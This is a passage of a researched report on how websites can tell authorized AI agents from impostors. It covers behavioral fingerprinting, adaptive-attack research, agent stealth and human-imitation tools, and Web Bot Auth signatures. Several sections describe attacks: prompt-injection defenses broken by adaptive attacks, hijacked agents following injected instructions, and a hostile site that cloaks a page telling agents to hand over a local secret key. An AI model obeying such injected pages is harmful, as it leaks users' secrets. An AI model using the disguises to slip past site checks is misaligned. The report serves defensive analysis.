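Large-scale attacks are the easiest to recognize. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports figures from Cequence, which sells bot protection. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from bots using the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. This was credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The bots made about 1.5 times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week.

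Some attackers also use many names. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one who posed as 32 different AI bots while hunting for credentials. In both cases, the site had many visits to judge from, and hardly any delegate would behave that way.

The thief in Ana's account is much harder to find because his visit consists of one successful login and one purchase. He may have bought her password from someone who ran an attack like the one on the marketplace, but the thousands of failed logins happened before he arrived.

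| Signal | Bulk attack | The thief with Ana's password | An honest agent that may look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed logins | Thousands | None | One with an outdated password, for a few attempts |
| Accounts used | Hundreds | One | One that books travel for a whole office |
| Volume | Very high | Low | One that compares fares all night |
| Location | Often unusual | The same cloud service as Ana's agent | Any agent that runs in the cloud |
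| Order details | Usually none | Perhaps a stranger's name or a new email address | One buying a ticket for a relative |

Legitimate agents now do many things that used to look suspicious. Of 281,627 agent visits that Cequence examined in mid-October, 85% involved reading pages or comparing products, but about one in seven involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. DataDome also found that AI agents were reaching login pages more often (Bosch, 2026, *Bad Bots, AI Agents Push Deeper Into High-Risk Online Activity*). A visit to a login page is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than it used to be.

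Speed and location have the same problem. Many sites check for "impossible travel", meaning two logins too far apart for one person to have made the trip in the time between them. Gradient's *Why Web Authentication Breaks for AI Agents* notes that an honest agent can fail this check because its cloud servers are on several continents. Gradient invests in companies that build browser agents, so it has an interest in looser checks, but the observation is plausible. Honest agents can also exceed limits on the number of requests, because they can work through the night and do several things at once.

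A case from a large telecom carrier shows how much a site can learn from traffic, and the limits of that evidence. Pogorelec reports that in September 2026, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of visits reached the carrier's websites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. The visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, looked at bills and put phones in carts, while presenting themselves as an ordinary desktop browser. The timing of a browser update distinguished this traffic from that of the carrier's customers, who took about two weeks to adopt the new version. This traffic switched almost completely in about 48 hours, as it would if one operator had updated all its cloud browsers together.

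This method identifies the service operating the agents, but it can't tell whether the customer or a thief is using that service, because both would have received the update in the same 48 hours. The carrier's systems scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring. That score describes the agents' behavior, so it wouldn't show whether any customers had their bills read without having asked for it.

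Order details are the rail company's best chance of catching the thief. A ticket in Ana's name, sent to Ana's address, is of little use to him, so he will often have to change something. The company could learn which changes matter from disputed payments. When Ana tells her bank that she never bought a ticket, the company gains a labeled example of an unauthorized visit. These labels arrive weeks late, and some are wrong because customers sometimes dispute purchases they did make. They would still be better evidence about authority than typing speed, because they come from the person whose permission is in question.

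### Experiments with benign and hijacked agents

A direct test would record visits to one website by one agent product running the same model throughout. Account holders would send some of the agents, and people without permission would send the rest. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, so nobody knows how large the total variation distance is between authorized and unauthorized visits. The closest experiments compare agents that follow their users with agents that an attacker has hijacked.

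*Agent-Sentry* (2026) has the largest of these datasets, with 5,380 traces from seven agents. The agent completed the user's task without interference in 3,299 traces and carried out an attacker's injected instructions in the other 2,081. The same agents produced both kinds of trace, so a classifier cannot tell them apart just by recognizing which agent is running.

The researchers built the dataset because existing tests offered only 5 to 15 handwritten tasks per agent, too few to learn how an agent normally behaves. They added paraphrased versions of the tasks, and a paraphrase could lead the agent to look up different information even when the goal stayed the same. This makes detection harder, because an unusual step may just be a different way of reaching the same result.

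*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a second system, which learns the usual structure of an agent's work and looks for departures from it. Each test scenario had 1,300 benign behaviors and 300 abnormal ones, which either broke the usual order of steps or contained steps that made no sense together. Liu and colleagues report that the system detected the abnormal behaviors effectively and that it also caught simulated attacks inside a technology company.

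Both systems work from records made inside the agent, such as which tools it called and where it got the information it passed to them. Ana's operator could keep such records, but the rail company sees only what happens on its own pages.

The labels are an even bigger obstacle. A hijacked agent behaves differently because it abandons its user's goal for somebody else's, but the thief's agent is still pursuing its user's goal, because the thief is its user. *Agent-Sentry* labels a trace benign if the agent satisfied the user's task without intervention, so the purchase from Ana's account would be labeled benign.

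### "Intent, not identity"

Several security companies now say that websites should worry less about who or what a visitor is and more about what it is trying to do. Arkose Labs' *Intent, Not Identity, Is What Replaces Bot Detection* presents chief executive Kevin Gosschalk's view that "Is this a bot?" is a dead question. Knowing that a visitor is a bot doesn't help a site decide whether to admit it, because the bot could be a customer's shopping agent, which the site would lose a sale by blocking, or a credential-stuffing program, which would let in fraud.

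The old division into good and bad bots has stopped working because bots no longer take directions only from their owners. Individual users now direct them as well, as Lee explains in *The age of agents*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, so checking the owner is no longer enough. According to the summary of Reyzelman (2026), *Intent, Not Identity*, identity schemes for agents have a related problem: they show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it.

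Behavioral analysis can catch attacks that other methods miss. Pogorelec reports that it blocked 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts at a global consumer brand in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. The figure comes from Cequence, which sells this kind of analysis, and it doesn't show how many legitimate logins the system blocked or how many attacks got through.

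A visitor's conduct often shows its intent, in the sense of what it is trying to do on the site, such as guess passwords or buy a ticket. But this kind of intent doesn't show whether the visitor is authorized. Ana's agent and the thief's agent are both trying to buy a ticket, so a system that identified this intent perfectly would treat them alike. To tell them apart, it would have to discover that the thief intends to spend Ana's money without her consent, which he has no reason to tell the rail company or even his agent.

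The research firm Forrester defines intent more broadly in *Intent Is The New Epicenter Of Agentic Security*, as the relationship between the objective an agent received, the constraints on it and the path it chose. To judge that relationship, Forrester wants security teams to examine goals, delegation, reasoning, tool calls and results. A company that runs its own agents may be able to collect all this. The rail company sees the result and part of the path, but it doesn't know the objective or the €150 limit. It would need to know what Ana had delegated before it could judge intent in this sense, so intent cannot replace delegation.

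Intent is hard to establish even for people with access to internal records. Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* observes that detecting harmful behavior is harder than logging actions, and understanding intent is harder still. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* agreed that it is still very hard to tell who is behind an action online, whom they represent and what they are after.

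Cequence recommends letting agents in, watching what they do, and reserving extra verification for payments, changes of payee and changes to account control. This advice is more modest than the slogan and easier to defend. The extra verification matters most for establishing authority, because it gives the site new evidence. Schnell likewise argues, about essays, that the limits depend on the particular observation. If the rail company asks Ana to approve a €90 ticket in an app on her phone, her answer depends on her decision in a way that pointer movements cannot.

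This only works if the request reaches Ana herself. The agent at the telecom carrier completed multi-factor authentication, so either a customer gave it the code or it could read the code itself. If Ana's agent can open her messages, it can approve its own purchases, and so can a thief's agent that has got into her email.

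## Do fingerprints hold up against an adversary who adapts?

A fingerprint that identifies ordinary agents almost perfectly can fail completely against an agent built to evade it, and can recover once the website retrains its detector on that agent's visits. Published results therefore depend heavily on which side adapted last before the measurements. Security researchers call an opponent who knows how a detector works and changes behavior in response an adaptive adversary. Research on image classifiers, done years before AI shopping agents appeared, showed how much difference such an opponent makes.

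### Three rounds of broken defenses

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. By 2017 researchers had tried many ways to make classifiers label these images correctly, with little success, and some had turned to detecting them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detectors they tested.

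One of the ten detectors caught 98.5% of adversarial examples on images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker took the detector into account, every attack succeeded, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration than before. Keeping a detector's exact settings secret gave little protection, because an attacker could train a similar detector and practice on that.

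Researchers responded by testing new defenses against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and got around all of them. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one, so they showed only that the new defense could stop that existing attack.

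Defenses for language models have also failed against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defense, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. Four of the 12 were detectors that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% of the time against the fourth.

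The title gives the reason. A defender commits to a detector, and the attacker can then try variations until one gets through.

A website is in some ways harder to attack than the four detectors were. In those automated attacks, the attacker saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The thief with Ana's password sees only whether the rail company accepts his purchase, and he may lose the stolen account if an attempt fails. The company can also change its detector without telling him. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful part of a defense, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Those may well include attacks by bots that try thousands of stolen passwords on one login page.

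### When the fingerprinter moves last

*Known By Their Actions*, a May 2026 paper by University of Oxford researchers, treats the website as the adversary and lets it adapt last. The website tries to identify which model a visiting agent runs on, and the agent's developer tries to prevent that.

The researchers ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, in the same harness, Midscene.js. Each model answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. A script recorded the clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes, and a classifier used 41 features of each visit to identify the model.

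Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognize, reached an F1 of 0.96 on one set of questions. The average F1 across all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the tasks, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. FP-Agent's scores were higher, but its task was easier because the products it distinguished had different harnesses.

Most of the evidence came from timing, especially how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied. The classifier needed a fairly long visit to use these timing patterns, and its average F1 rose from 0.27 after ten events to 0.72 after 100.

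The researchers then changed the conditions between training and testing. In the table, F1 is again an average over the models.

| Change | Training sessions | Test sessions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness (six models, chance 0.17) | One harness | Same harness | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| | One harness | The other harness | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| | Both harnesses | Either harness | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Instructions (four models, chance 0.25) | Original | Original | 0.917 |
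| | Original | Fixed procedure | 0.443 |
| | Fixed procedure | Fixed procedure | 0.955 |
| | Both | Fixed procedure | 0.910 |

A classifier trained on one harness did about as well as guessing on the other, because the harness determines which actions a model can take and how it carries them out. Training on both harnesses largely solved the problem. Classifiers also did poorly on websites they weren't trained on. One trained on Wikipedia visits had an F1 of 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon visits had 0.26 on Wikipedia. A site can get around this by training a classifier on visits to its own pages, but nobody could publish one fingerprint of a model for every website to use.

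The classifier was much worse at detecting a model missing from its training data than at naming one it had trained on. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could separate that model's visits from those of the known models. AUROC was above 0.60 for most models and reached 0.84 for GPT-5.4, but it fell to 0.38 for Seed-2.0-Lite on one of the shopping tasks. A score below 0.5 means the classifier tended to rate the unknown model's visits as more familiar than those of models it had trained on.

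The researchers also tried two disguises, one of which added random delays between an agent's actions. The classifier's accuracy dropped sharply as the delays grew, but it largely recovered after the researchers retrained the classifier on visits with these delays. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agents clicked, how often they followed links and what kinds of keys they pressed.

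The other disguise was a prompt that told every model to start with one short search, inspect the results in order and avoid going back to earlier pages. This cut F1 from 0.917 to 0.443, but retraining raised it to 0.955. The models still differed in how they followed the instructions.

Both disguises failed because the fingerprinter could retrain the classifier after the agent's developer had chosen the disguise. In Carlini and Wagner's work, the side trying to escape detection adapted last, and it succeeded. The Oxford experiment doesn't show that disguise is hopeless, because it didn't test a new disguise designed against the retrained classifier, which the researchers leave for future work.

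Retraining the classifier took about three seconds of computing time for 14 models, but it also requires labeled examples. Collecting the visits for all the tasks took about three days, and the fees for the commercial models came to $2,890. The researchers knew which model had produced each visit because they had run the agents themselves. A rail company could do the same with any agent product it can buy, but not with a private tool that a criminal has built.

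### Disguises that made bots easier to spot

Sellers of fake web traffic have been disguising their bots for years. In autumn 2023, researchers at the University of California, Davis, bought visits from 20 services that advertised their traffic as realistic and undetectable. They gave each service its own secret web address, so they could be sure that all 507,080 requests came from bots (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *FP-Inconsistent*). Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, caught 55% and 47% of the requests, though their makers advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%.

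The bots had altered their browser fingerprints, but the altered details often contradicted one another. For example, a visitor might claim to use a certain phone but report a screen size that phone doesn't have. Real devices have only a limited number of combinations of details, so Venugopalan and colleagues looked for pairs that varied more than real devices would allow and turned them into rules. The rules reduced the traffic that got past DataDome by 48% and BotD by 45%. About 23% of all requests would still have evaded DataDome, and 29% would have evaded BotD.

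The rules also flagged about 3% of real users, which would be roughly 3,200 people a day on a site with 100,000 daily human visitors. A site might accept this if it only gave flagged visitors an extra check, but the error rate would be hard to justify if it blocked them outright.

AI agents with stealth settings have run into the same problem. In a study published in June 2026, Fayolle and colleagues from Inria and other French institutions put nine test sites behind different defenses, including a written request for bots to stay away, a filter on the user-agent string, two CAPTCHA services, a computational puzzle, Cloudflare's tools and two combinations of defenses.

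Two of the six AI agents passed every defense: OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, and the Claude extension for Chrome. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers switched the extension to Opus 4.5, it failed one of the CAPTCHAs. It found the right place on the screen but couldn't click it.

Stealth settings often made agents easier to detect. The cloud version of Browser Use passed Google's reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's bot controls in its normal mode but failed both in stealth mode. One likely reason is that nearly all its stealth visits came from data-center addresses with a poor reputation, while its normal visits came almost entirely from residential ones. Crawl4AI, another open-source agent, changed some browser details in stealth mode, which produced combinations that human visitors rarely have. Even so, its stealth mode got past Cloudflare's bot controls,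 which had stopped its normal mode.

These stealth modes were product settings that the researchers switched on. Nobody had repeatedly tested them against the nine sites and improved them after each failure. The results are good evidence that a careless disguise can backfire, but much weaker evidence about an adversary who keeps adapting.

The study also found that connection fingerprints are less useful when agents run on users' own machines, because those agents share them with ordinary browsers. A classifier that used only the set-up of the encrypted connection identified the visiting tool 45% of the time. Browser features alone gave 93%, and all the layers together gave 99.3%. The agents that passed every defense were therefore still recognizable to a classifier trained on their visits. The defenses on the nine sites either did not check those signals or did not act on them.

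### CAPTCHAs against models that can see

CAPTCHAs have had a similar history. Fayolle and colleagues recount how they moved over two decades from distorted text to images, audio and small games as machine learning solved the older kinds. Attackers also paid people to solve them. Many newer CAPTCHAs show most visitors no puzzle and instead examine the browser and pointer movement, so they depend on fingerprinting too.

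Models that process images have made most of the remaining puzzles unreliable. *COGNITION* (2025) tested such models on a range of CAPTCHAs. On most recognition puzzles, their success rate on a single attempt was well above 40%, the paper's limit for a working CAPTCHA. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on one attempt will succeed within three attempts more than 90% of the time. Success rates stayed below 30% on six harder types, and puzzles that involved counting dice or matching rotated objects remained practically unsolvable.

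Designers have since built puzzles around what agents do badly. Those in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026) require actions such as dragging and rotating objects. People solved 98.8% of them on the first attempt, while none of the agents tested could solve them reliably. The agents often looked at the right part of the puzzle and then did the wrong thing, such as pressing submit instead of dragging an object. Developers have released stronger models since, so a site could not count on the same result in December.

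Even a perfect CAPTCHA would be little help with Ana's ticket, because it would stop both her agent and the thief's, and the thief could then solve the puzzle himself.

### How human can an agent be made to look?

Several experiments in 2026 measured imitation directly. *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recorded people of different ages and several agents using 21 phone apps, and described each swipe with 24 features, such as speed and curvature. A trained classifier recognized the unmodified agents' swipes almost perfectly. The agents swiped in straight lines, and their taps lasted almost no time. One agent typically paused for 5 to 10 seconds between actions, and another for 50 to 80 seconds.

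The researchers then modified the agents to look more human. This worked well against checks on a single feature. For instance, the accuracy of a check on tap length fell from nearly perfect to a little over 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The changes worked much less well against the classifier that used all 24 features, which remained about 95% to 100% accurate.

Hiding the pauses interfered most with the agents' tasks. Filling them with meaningless actions made the agents' rhythm look human, but the extra actions sometimes changed the screen without the agent knowing. In trip planning, the success rate fell from 75% to 15%. It was 71% with the other disguises and no filler actions, so the filler probably caused most of the drop. Success also fell in shopping and office tasks but rose in video apps, so the effect depends on the task, and some of the variation may be chance. The extra actions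 were also repetitive, and the swipes became easier to detect.

Zhu and colleagues' figures indicate that the agents could fool simple checks with little loss of performance, but not a classifier that used many features together. This is narrower than their own conclusion that agents can imitate people well without losing performance.

Imitation on the web has improved quickly. In the Munich study, Choudhary and colleagues tried computer-generated pointer movements and replays of real human ones, but their classifier still caught the agents. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was because the automation tool left out some of the events that a physical mouse produces, not because of the movements themselves.

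Nilforushan and colleagues at Simon Fraser University published an experiment in November with DarkAgent, a research agent they built to disguise both its browser and its behavior. They tried it on 80 short benchmark tasks on live websites with commercial bot protection, and it got in on 71 (89%). The best earlier result was 77%, although the benchmark's developers had measured it on a different date. The test counted only whether the page opened, not whether the agent finished the task. DarkAgent also connected from residential IP addresses, so the result doesn't show how much the disguise alone contributed.

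The researchers also tested DarkAgent on the version of FP-Agent that Wang and colleagues released. FP-Agent labeled all 30 disguised sessions human, but none when the imitation was turned off. Some freely available imitation tools did almost as well as DarkAgent, so an attacker could fool this classifier without developing a new tool.

FP-Agent was trained only on agents that were not trying to look human. Its features also leave out pointer speed and acceleration, so an imitator didn't have to reproduce them. Nilforushan and colleagues used the classifier as released, so it had not adapted to DarkAgent's disguises. Retraining it on disguised sessions would probably recover some of the lost accuracy. The researchers also trained new classifiers to distinguish generated typing and pointer movements from human ones, and found DarkAgent's harder to detect than those of earlier tools. They found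 that disguising only the browser or only the behavior left an agent detectable, and that the timing between actions remained a useful signal even when both were disguised.

Timing was also the main clue in the Oxford study and the hardest thing to hide in the phone study. This is probably because an agent can easily add delay but cannot act before its model has finished. Timing will become a weaker clue if models respond faster.

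In the same test, FP-Agent also misidentified visitors that were not trying to disguise themselves. Some sessions with ordinary automated input used browsers and set-ups that FP-Agent had not been trained on. FP-Agent has no label for an unknown visitor, and in five of the six set-ups it most often chose the label Manus, although none of the visitors was Manus. A website that used those labels to admit Manus would also have admitted the mislabeled visitors, even though they had not tried to impersonate it.

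### What each side has to keep paying for

To pass as a person, an agent has to get many details right at once and keep them right as browsers change. One wrong detail can expose it even if the rest are perfect. Some disguises also make the agent worse at its job. But one skilled team can build and maintain a disguise and sell it to thousands of customers, as the traffic sellers in *FP-Inconsistent* did. The customers don't need to understand how it works.

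A website has to collect new labeled visits whenever a product changes its harness, a developer releases a model or a new imitation tool appears. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during a four-month study. Nilforushan and colleagues found that a detector trained on one imitation tool could fail on another, so training on a single tool isn't enough. A company such as DataDome can spread the cost over many customers, but its training data will always be missing some private tools.

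The website also has to avoid turning away its human customers, a constraint that sellers of tools for disguising agents don't face. As agents come to resemble people more closely, the best accuracy any detector could achieve in theory falls, and the site must either let more agents through or block more people.

These costs affect attackers differently. Fayolle and colleagues point out that AI agents cost more to run than simple scripts, which for now makes large-scale use too expensive for many operators. They expect the difference to shrink. A detector that forces a password-guessing operation to use full browsers and careful imitation could make many of its attempts unprofitable. It would do little to discourage an attacker who needs to get through only once, and it would not stop the thief in Ana's account, who needs no disguise.

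Fingerprints are therefore more useful for reducing the volume of unwanted traffic than for deciding whether to allow a single purchase. Sites that use them need to measure their accuracy repeatedly, with recent agents and with people trying to evade them, because results from even a few months ago may no longer apply.

### How a hostile site can use the same fingerprints

Any website can collect fingerprints, including one built to harm the agent's user. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a site that recognizes AI agents and shows them a different page than it shows people. The agent's page can contain a prompt injection designed to make the agent hand over private data. If Ana checks the site herself, she sees nothing wrong, and a security scanner that looks like an ordinary visitor may also miss the injection.

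Zychlinski tested the idea on an internal documentation website for programmers. People saw the normal documentation, while agents saw a page that required them to "authenticate" with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded against the coding tool Cursor with all three models he tried, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test covered only one site and three models from 2025, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work now.

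Knowing the exact model would also help an attacker. Models differ in which injected instructions they follow, and *Known By Their Actions* points out that a site could identify the model first and then choose an attack known to work on it. The agent would have no direct sign that it was being identified, because the site would only be recording ordinary clicks and pauses. A site could also give an expensive model confusing pages that make it reason for longer, at the user's expense. Or it could show false information to one model only, so that an auditor using another model would not see it.

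Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their browser details to make recognition harder, but this conflicts with what honest websites need. If Ana's agent kept changing its reported screen size and browser version, the rail company might see the same kinds of contradictions that exposed the paid bots and the stealth modes. Keeping the fingerprint stable makes the agent easier for the rail company to recognize, but also easier for a hostile site to target. Announcing the agent's identity openly has the same drawback. Zychlinski notes that OpenAI and some other companies already publish ways to recognize their agents, and hostile sites can read these too.

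## How does a signed web request prove which service sent it?

A valid signature shows a website that a request came from someone holding the private key that matches a public key on the operator's domain. An impostor who has copied the agent's name, browser details and pointer movements cannot produce a valid signature without that key. But the signature identifies the service, not its customer, so a thief who uses the same hosted agent as Ana gets a valid signature too.

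The main scheme for AI agents is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025. An IETF working group adopted the draft by Meunier and Major on September 1, 2026. Web Bot Auth builds on *HTTP Message Signatures*, a February 2024 standard by Backman, Richer and Sporny that defines a general way to sign chosen parts of a web request.

The 2024 standard doesn't specify how a site obtains the public key. In *OpenAI Use Case*, a presentation to the IETF, Panero complained that setting up keys by hand doesn't scale. Web Bot Auth solves this with a key directory, a file of public keys at a fixed address on the operator's domain. A site can then check an agent's signature even if it has never dealt with the agent's operator.

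### From the key to a verified request

1. The operator creates a key pair and puts the public key in its directory.
2. Before sending a request, the agent's software assembles a short text from parts of it, such as the website's name and the page. It adds the time and the key's ID, and signs the text with the private key.
3. The software sends the request with three extra headers. Signature-Agent gives the address of the directory. Signature-Input lists the signed parts in order, along with the times and the key's ID. Signature contains the signature.
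4. The site fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and finds the key with that ID.
5. The site assembles the same text from the request it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it.

The site assembles the signed text from the request it receives rather than getting it separately, so if someone changes a signed part along the way, the text will be different and the signature check will fail.

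Many websites leave this work to the company that filters their traffic. Akamai, for example, fetches the directory and checks the signature on its own servers, and the website's owner decides whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent.

If the directory is offline and the site has no saved key, the site cannot tell whether a signature is valid. Meunier and Major call such a request "unverified" and advise sites to treat it as neither trustworthy nor forged.

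### A signed request from ChatGPT

SeatGeek's *Chasing Signatures* reproduces the signature headers of a request that ChatGPT's agent sent to the ticket seller's event search in August 2025. The table lists everything in the signed text, with the times converted from timestamps.

| Signed item | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Website | api.seatgeek.com | Makes the signature useless at any other site |
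| Method | GET | Prevents reuse for submitting a form |
| Path | /2/events | Prevents reuse for another page |
| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com | Says where to find the key |
| Created | August 11, 2025, 09:20:31 UTC | Lets the site reject old signatures |
| Expires | One hour later | Limits how long a copy works |
| Key ID | A code calculated from the public key | Picks the right key from the directory |
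| Nonce | A long random string | Lets the site notice a repeated signature |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Marks the signature's purpose |
| Algorithm | Ed25519 | Names the signature method |

The signature does not cover the search details, because the signed path excludes the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. In SeatGeek's test code for this request, the query string limits the search to events within 50 miles of a certain place. Someone who obtained the headers could change 50 miles to 500, and the signature would still be valid.

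The check also fails if the two sides assemble the text slightly differently. SeatGeek's engineers ran into this with misplaced quotation marks and a query string that should have been left out. Once their code worked, it added 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds to each ChatGPT request, about 3% of the usual delay at that point in their system. The added delay is therefore a weak reason for a site not to check signatures.

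### What each protection leaves open

Meunier and Major require the signature to cover the website's name or the full address of the page, together with the Signature-Agent header. Signing any other part of the request is optional. The body, which carries the contents of a submitted form, is unprotected unless the agent sends and signs a digest, a short code calculated from the body. They left the digest optional because most automated traffic only involves reading pages, and requiring one would force every agent to hold the whole body in memory before sending it.

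A ticket purchase is different, because the passenger's name will usually be in the body. If Ana's agent signs only the website's name, any intermediary that handles the request could replace her name with another without invalidating the signature. A signed digest of the body prevents this only if the rail company compares it with the body it receives. Backman and colleagues warn that checking the signature alone isn't enough. They also encourage sites to set stricter rules than the standard's minimum, so the rail company could refuse any purchase whose signature doesn't cover the body.

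The expiry time limits how long someone can replay a copied request. Encryption hides the headers from outsiders on the network, so a copy is more likely to come from a server log or an intermediary. ChatGPT's signature was valid for an hour, well within the 24-hour maximum that Meunier and Major recommend. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare recommends an expiry time of about a minute because it does not check whether it has seen a nonce before.

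To check nonces, a site has to store each one until the signature expires and share the record among all its servers. Otherwise, a copied request could succeed at a server that has no record of the original. Web Bot Auth does not require agents to send a nonce or sites to check it. A site can instead refuse a request and ask for a new signature that includes a nonce the site chooses. Someone who has only a copy of the request cannot make that signature. The extra exchange would slow down ordinary browsing, but the delay would be acceptable on a payment page.

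A site is also vulnerable if it saves public keys by ID alone. Suppose an attacker sets up a domain, publishes his own key there and sends a correctly signed request, so that the site saves his key. He signs his next request with the same key but gives chatgpt.com as the Signature-Agent. The site finds the saved key, the signature matches, and the site records a visit from ChatGPT. OpenAI can't stop this by changing its keys, because the site never consults OpenAI's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key by both its ID and the address that published it.

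Sites also need to keep their copies of the keys up to date. In SeatGeek's test code, OpenAI's public key has an expiry date of August 8, three days before the agent signed the request. OpenAI may have published a later expiry date for the same key by then, and a site with an old copy would miss the change.

An old copy of a public key is more dangerous if someone steals the matching private key. The operator can remove the public key from its directory, but Web Bot Auth has no way to notify the sites that saved it, so they keep accepting it until they refresh their copies. In Meunier and Major's example, a site may keep its copy for a day, so the attacker could have up to a day to sign requests in the operator's name. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster protection. These make old signatures expire sooner, but they do little against an attacker who can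 make new ones with the stolen key.

Even a successful check shows only that whoever controls a domain published the key. An attacker can register a plausible domain name, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The site receiving the request must then decide whether to trust that domain, often by relying on a list kept by a company such as Cloudflare.

### Who signs and who checks

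Companies were using Web Bot Auth long before the working group adopted it. Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its verified bots program on July 1, 2025, according to Rijo. In August, Cloudflare added a category for agents that end users direct. Lee named ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as its first members.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed on October 30, when it introduced signing for a cloud browser that businesses rent for their agents (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)*, 2025). On November 21, it announced that its web firewall could check signatures and would automatically allow verified AI agents (AWS, 2025). DataDome and Vercel, which hosts websites, also check signatures, and Vercel now lets ChatGPT's signed requests through its bot protection.

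Google has moved more cautiously. Its user-directed agents identify themselves as Google-Agent, a name that Google's *Changelog* lists as added on March 20, 2026. Instructions for checking their signatures followed on May 4. In *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google says it signs only some of these agents' requests and recommends that sites also keep checking IP addresses. A rail company that rejected every unsigned request from Google-Agent would therefore turn away genuine ones.

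Sites also have to cope with changes to the draft. Google sends the Signature-Agent header in the current format, which attaches a label to the address. ChatGPT's request to SeatGeek used an older format without the label. Meunier and Major allow sites to accept both, but a site that checks signatures with its own code has to handle the difference.

Nobody appears to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a signature. It can't be reliably inferred from the list of companies that support signing, because support may be partial or optional. AWS's customers can leave signing off, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser (US East 1)*, an entry in Botcrawl's bot directory, so signed visits don't represent all of that browser's sessions. Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature, but their statement covers requests from people as well as agents. They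 add that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature, which doesn't settle how the site should treat unsigned visitors.

### Ana's request and the thief's

If Ana and the thief both use ChatGPT's cloud browser, OpenAI's servers sign requests from both of them the same way. The rail company checks the signatures against the directory at chatgpt.com and finds them all valid.

OpenAI encourages sites to let verified cloud-browser traffic through to sign-in and checkout. That is reasonable advice for a shop that would otherwise block Ana's agent, but the thief uses her password and saved card on those same pages. The rail company can follow the advice safely only if it treats the signature as a reason not to block the software and decides separately whether to accept the purchase. SeatGeek similarly keeps applying its rate limits and other defenses to signed requests, because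 a compromised or badly built agent could send harmful ones.

Meunier and Major explicitly say that a valid signature does not prove that an agent is honest or that its request is authorized. Some companies describe signatures as if they proved more. Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers, writes that Web Bot Auth will let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. Browserbase may have good reasons to trust its customers, but it would have to learn their intentions some other way.

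A signature does rule out one of the impostors from the train ticket example, the script that merely sends the agent's name. The rail company also knows from the signature whom to contact after a fraud. OpenAI can presumably identify the account behind a request, although the rail company cannot.

### Keys for individual customers

An operator could give each customer a separate key. The table shows whose name a website sees under the arrangements that several operators describe.

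| Service | What carries a signature | Whose name the site sees |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | All its requests | OpenAI's |
| Google-Agent | Some requests | Google's |
| AWS AgentCore Browser | Sessions with signing turned on | AWS's; customers' own planned |
| Browserbase | Its signed browser traffic | Browserbase's |
| Anchor Browser | Its signed browser traffic | Anchor's |
| Kernel | Sessions that a customer sets up to sign | The customer's |

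Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Browserbase* lists a single key directory for the whole service and notes that end users can control the traffic. Anchor Browser likewise publishes its own key for its customers' traffic.

AWS plans to change this by introducing customer-specific keys once the protocol is final, according to its *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*. AWS had not introduced them by September 2026, according to Rijo. The settings in AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput* let a customer turn signing on or off but not supply a key.

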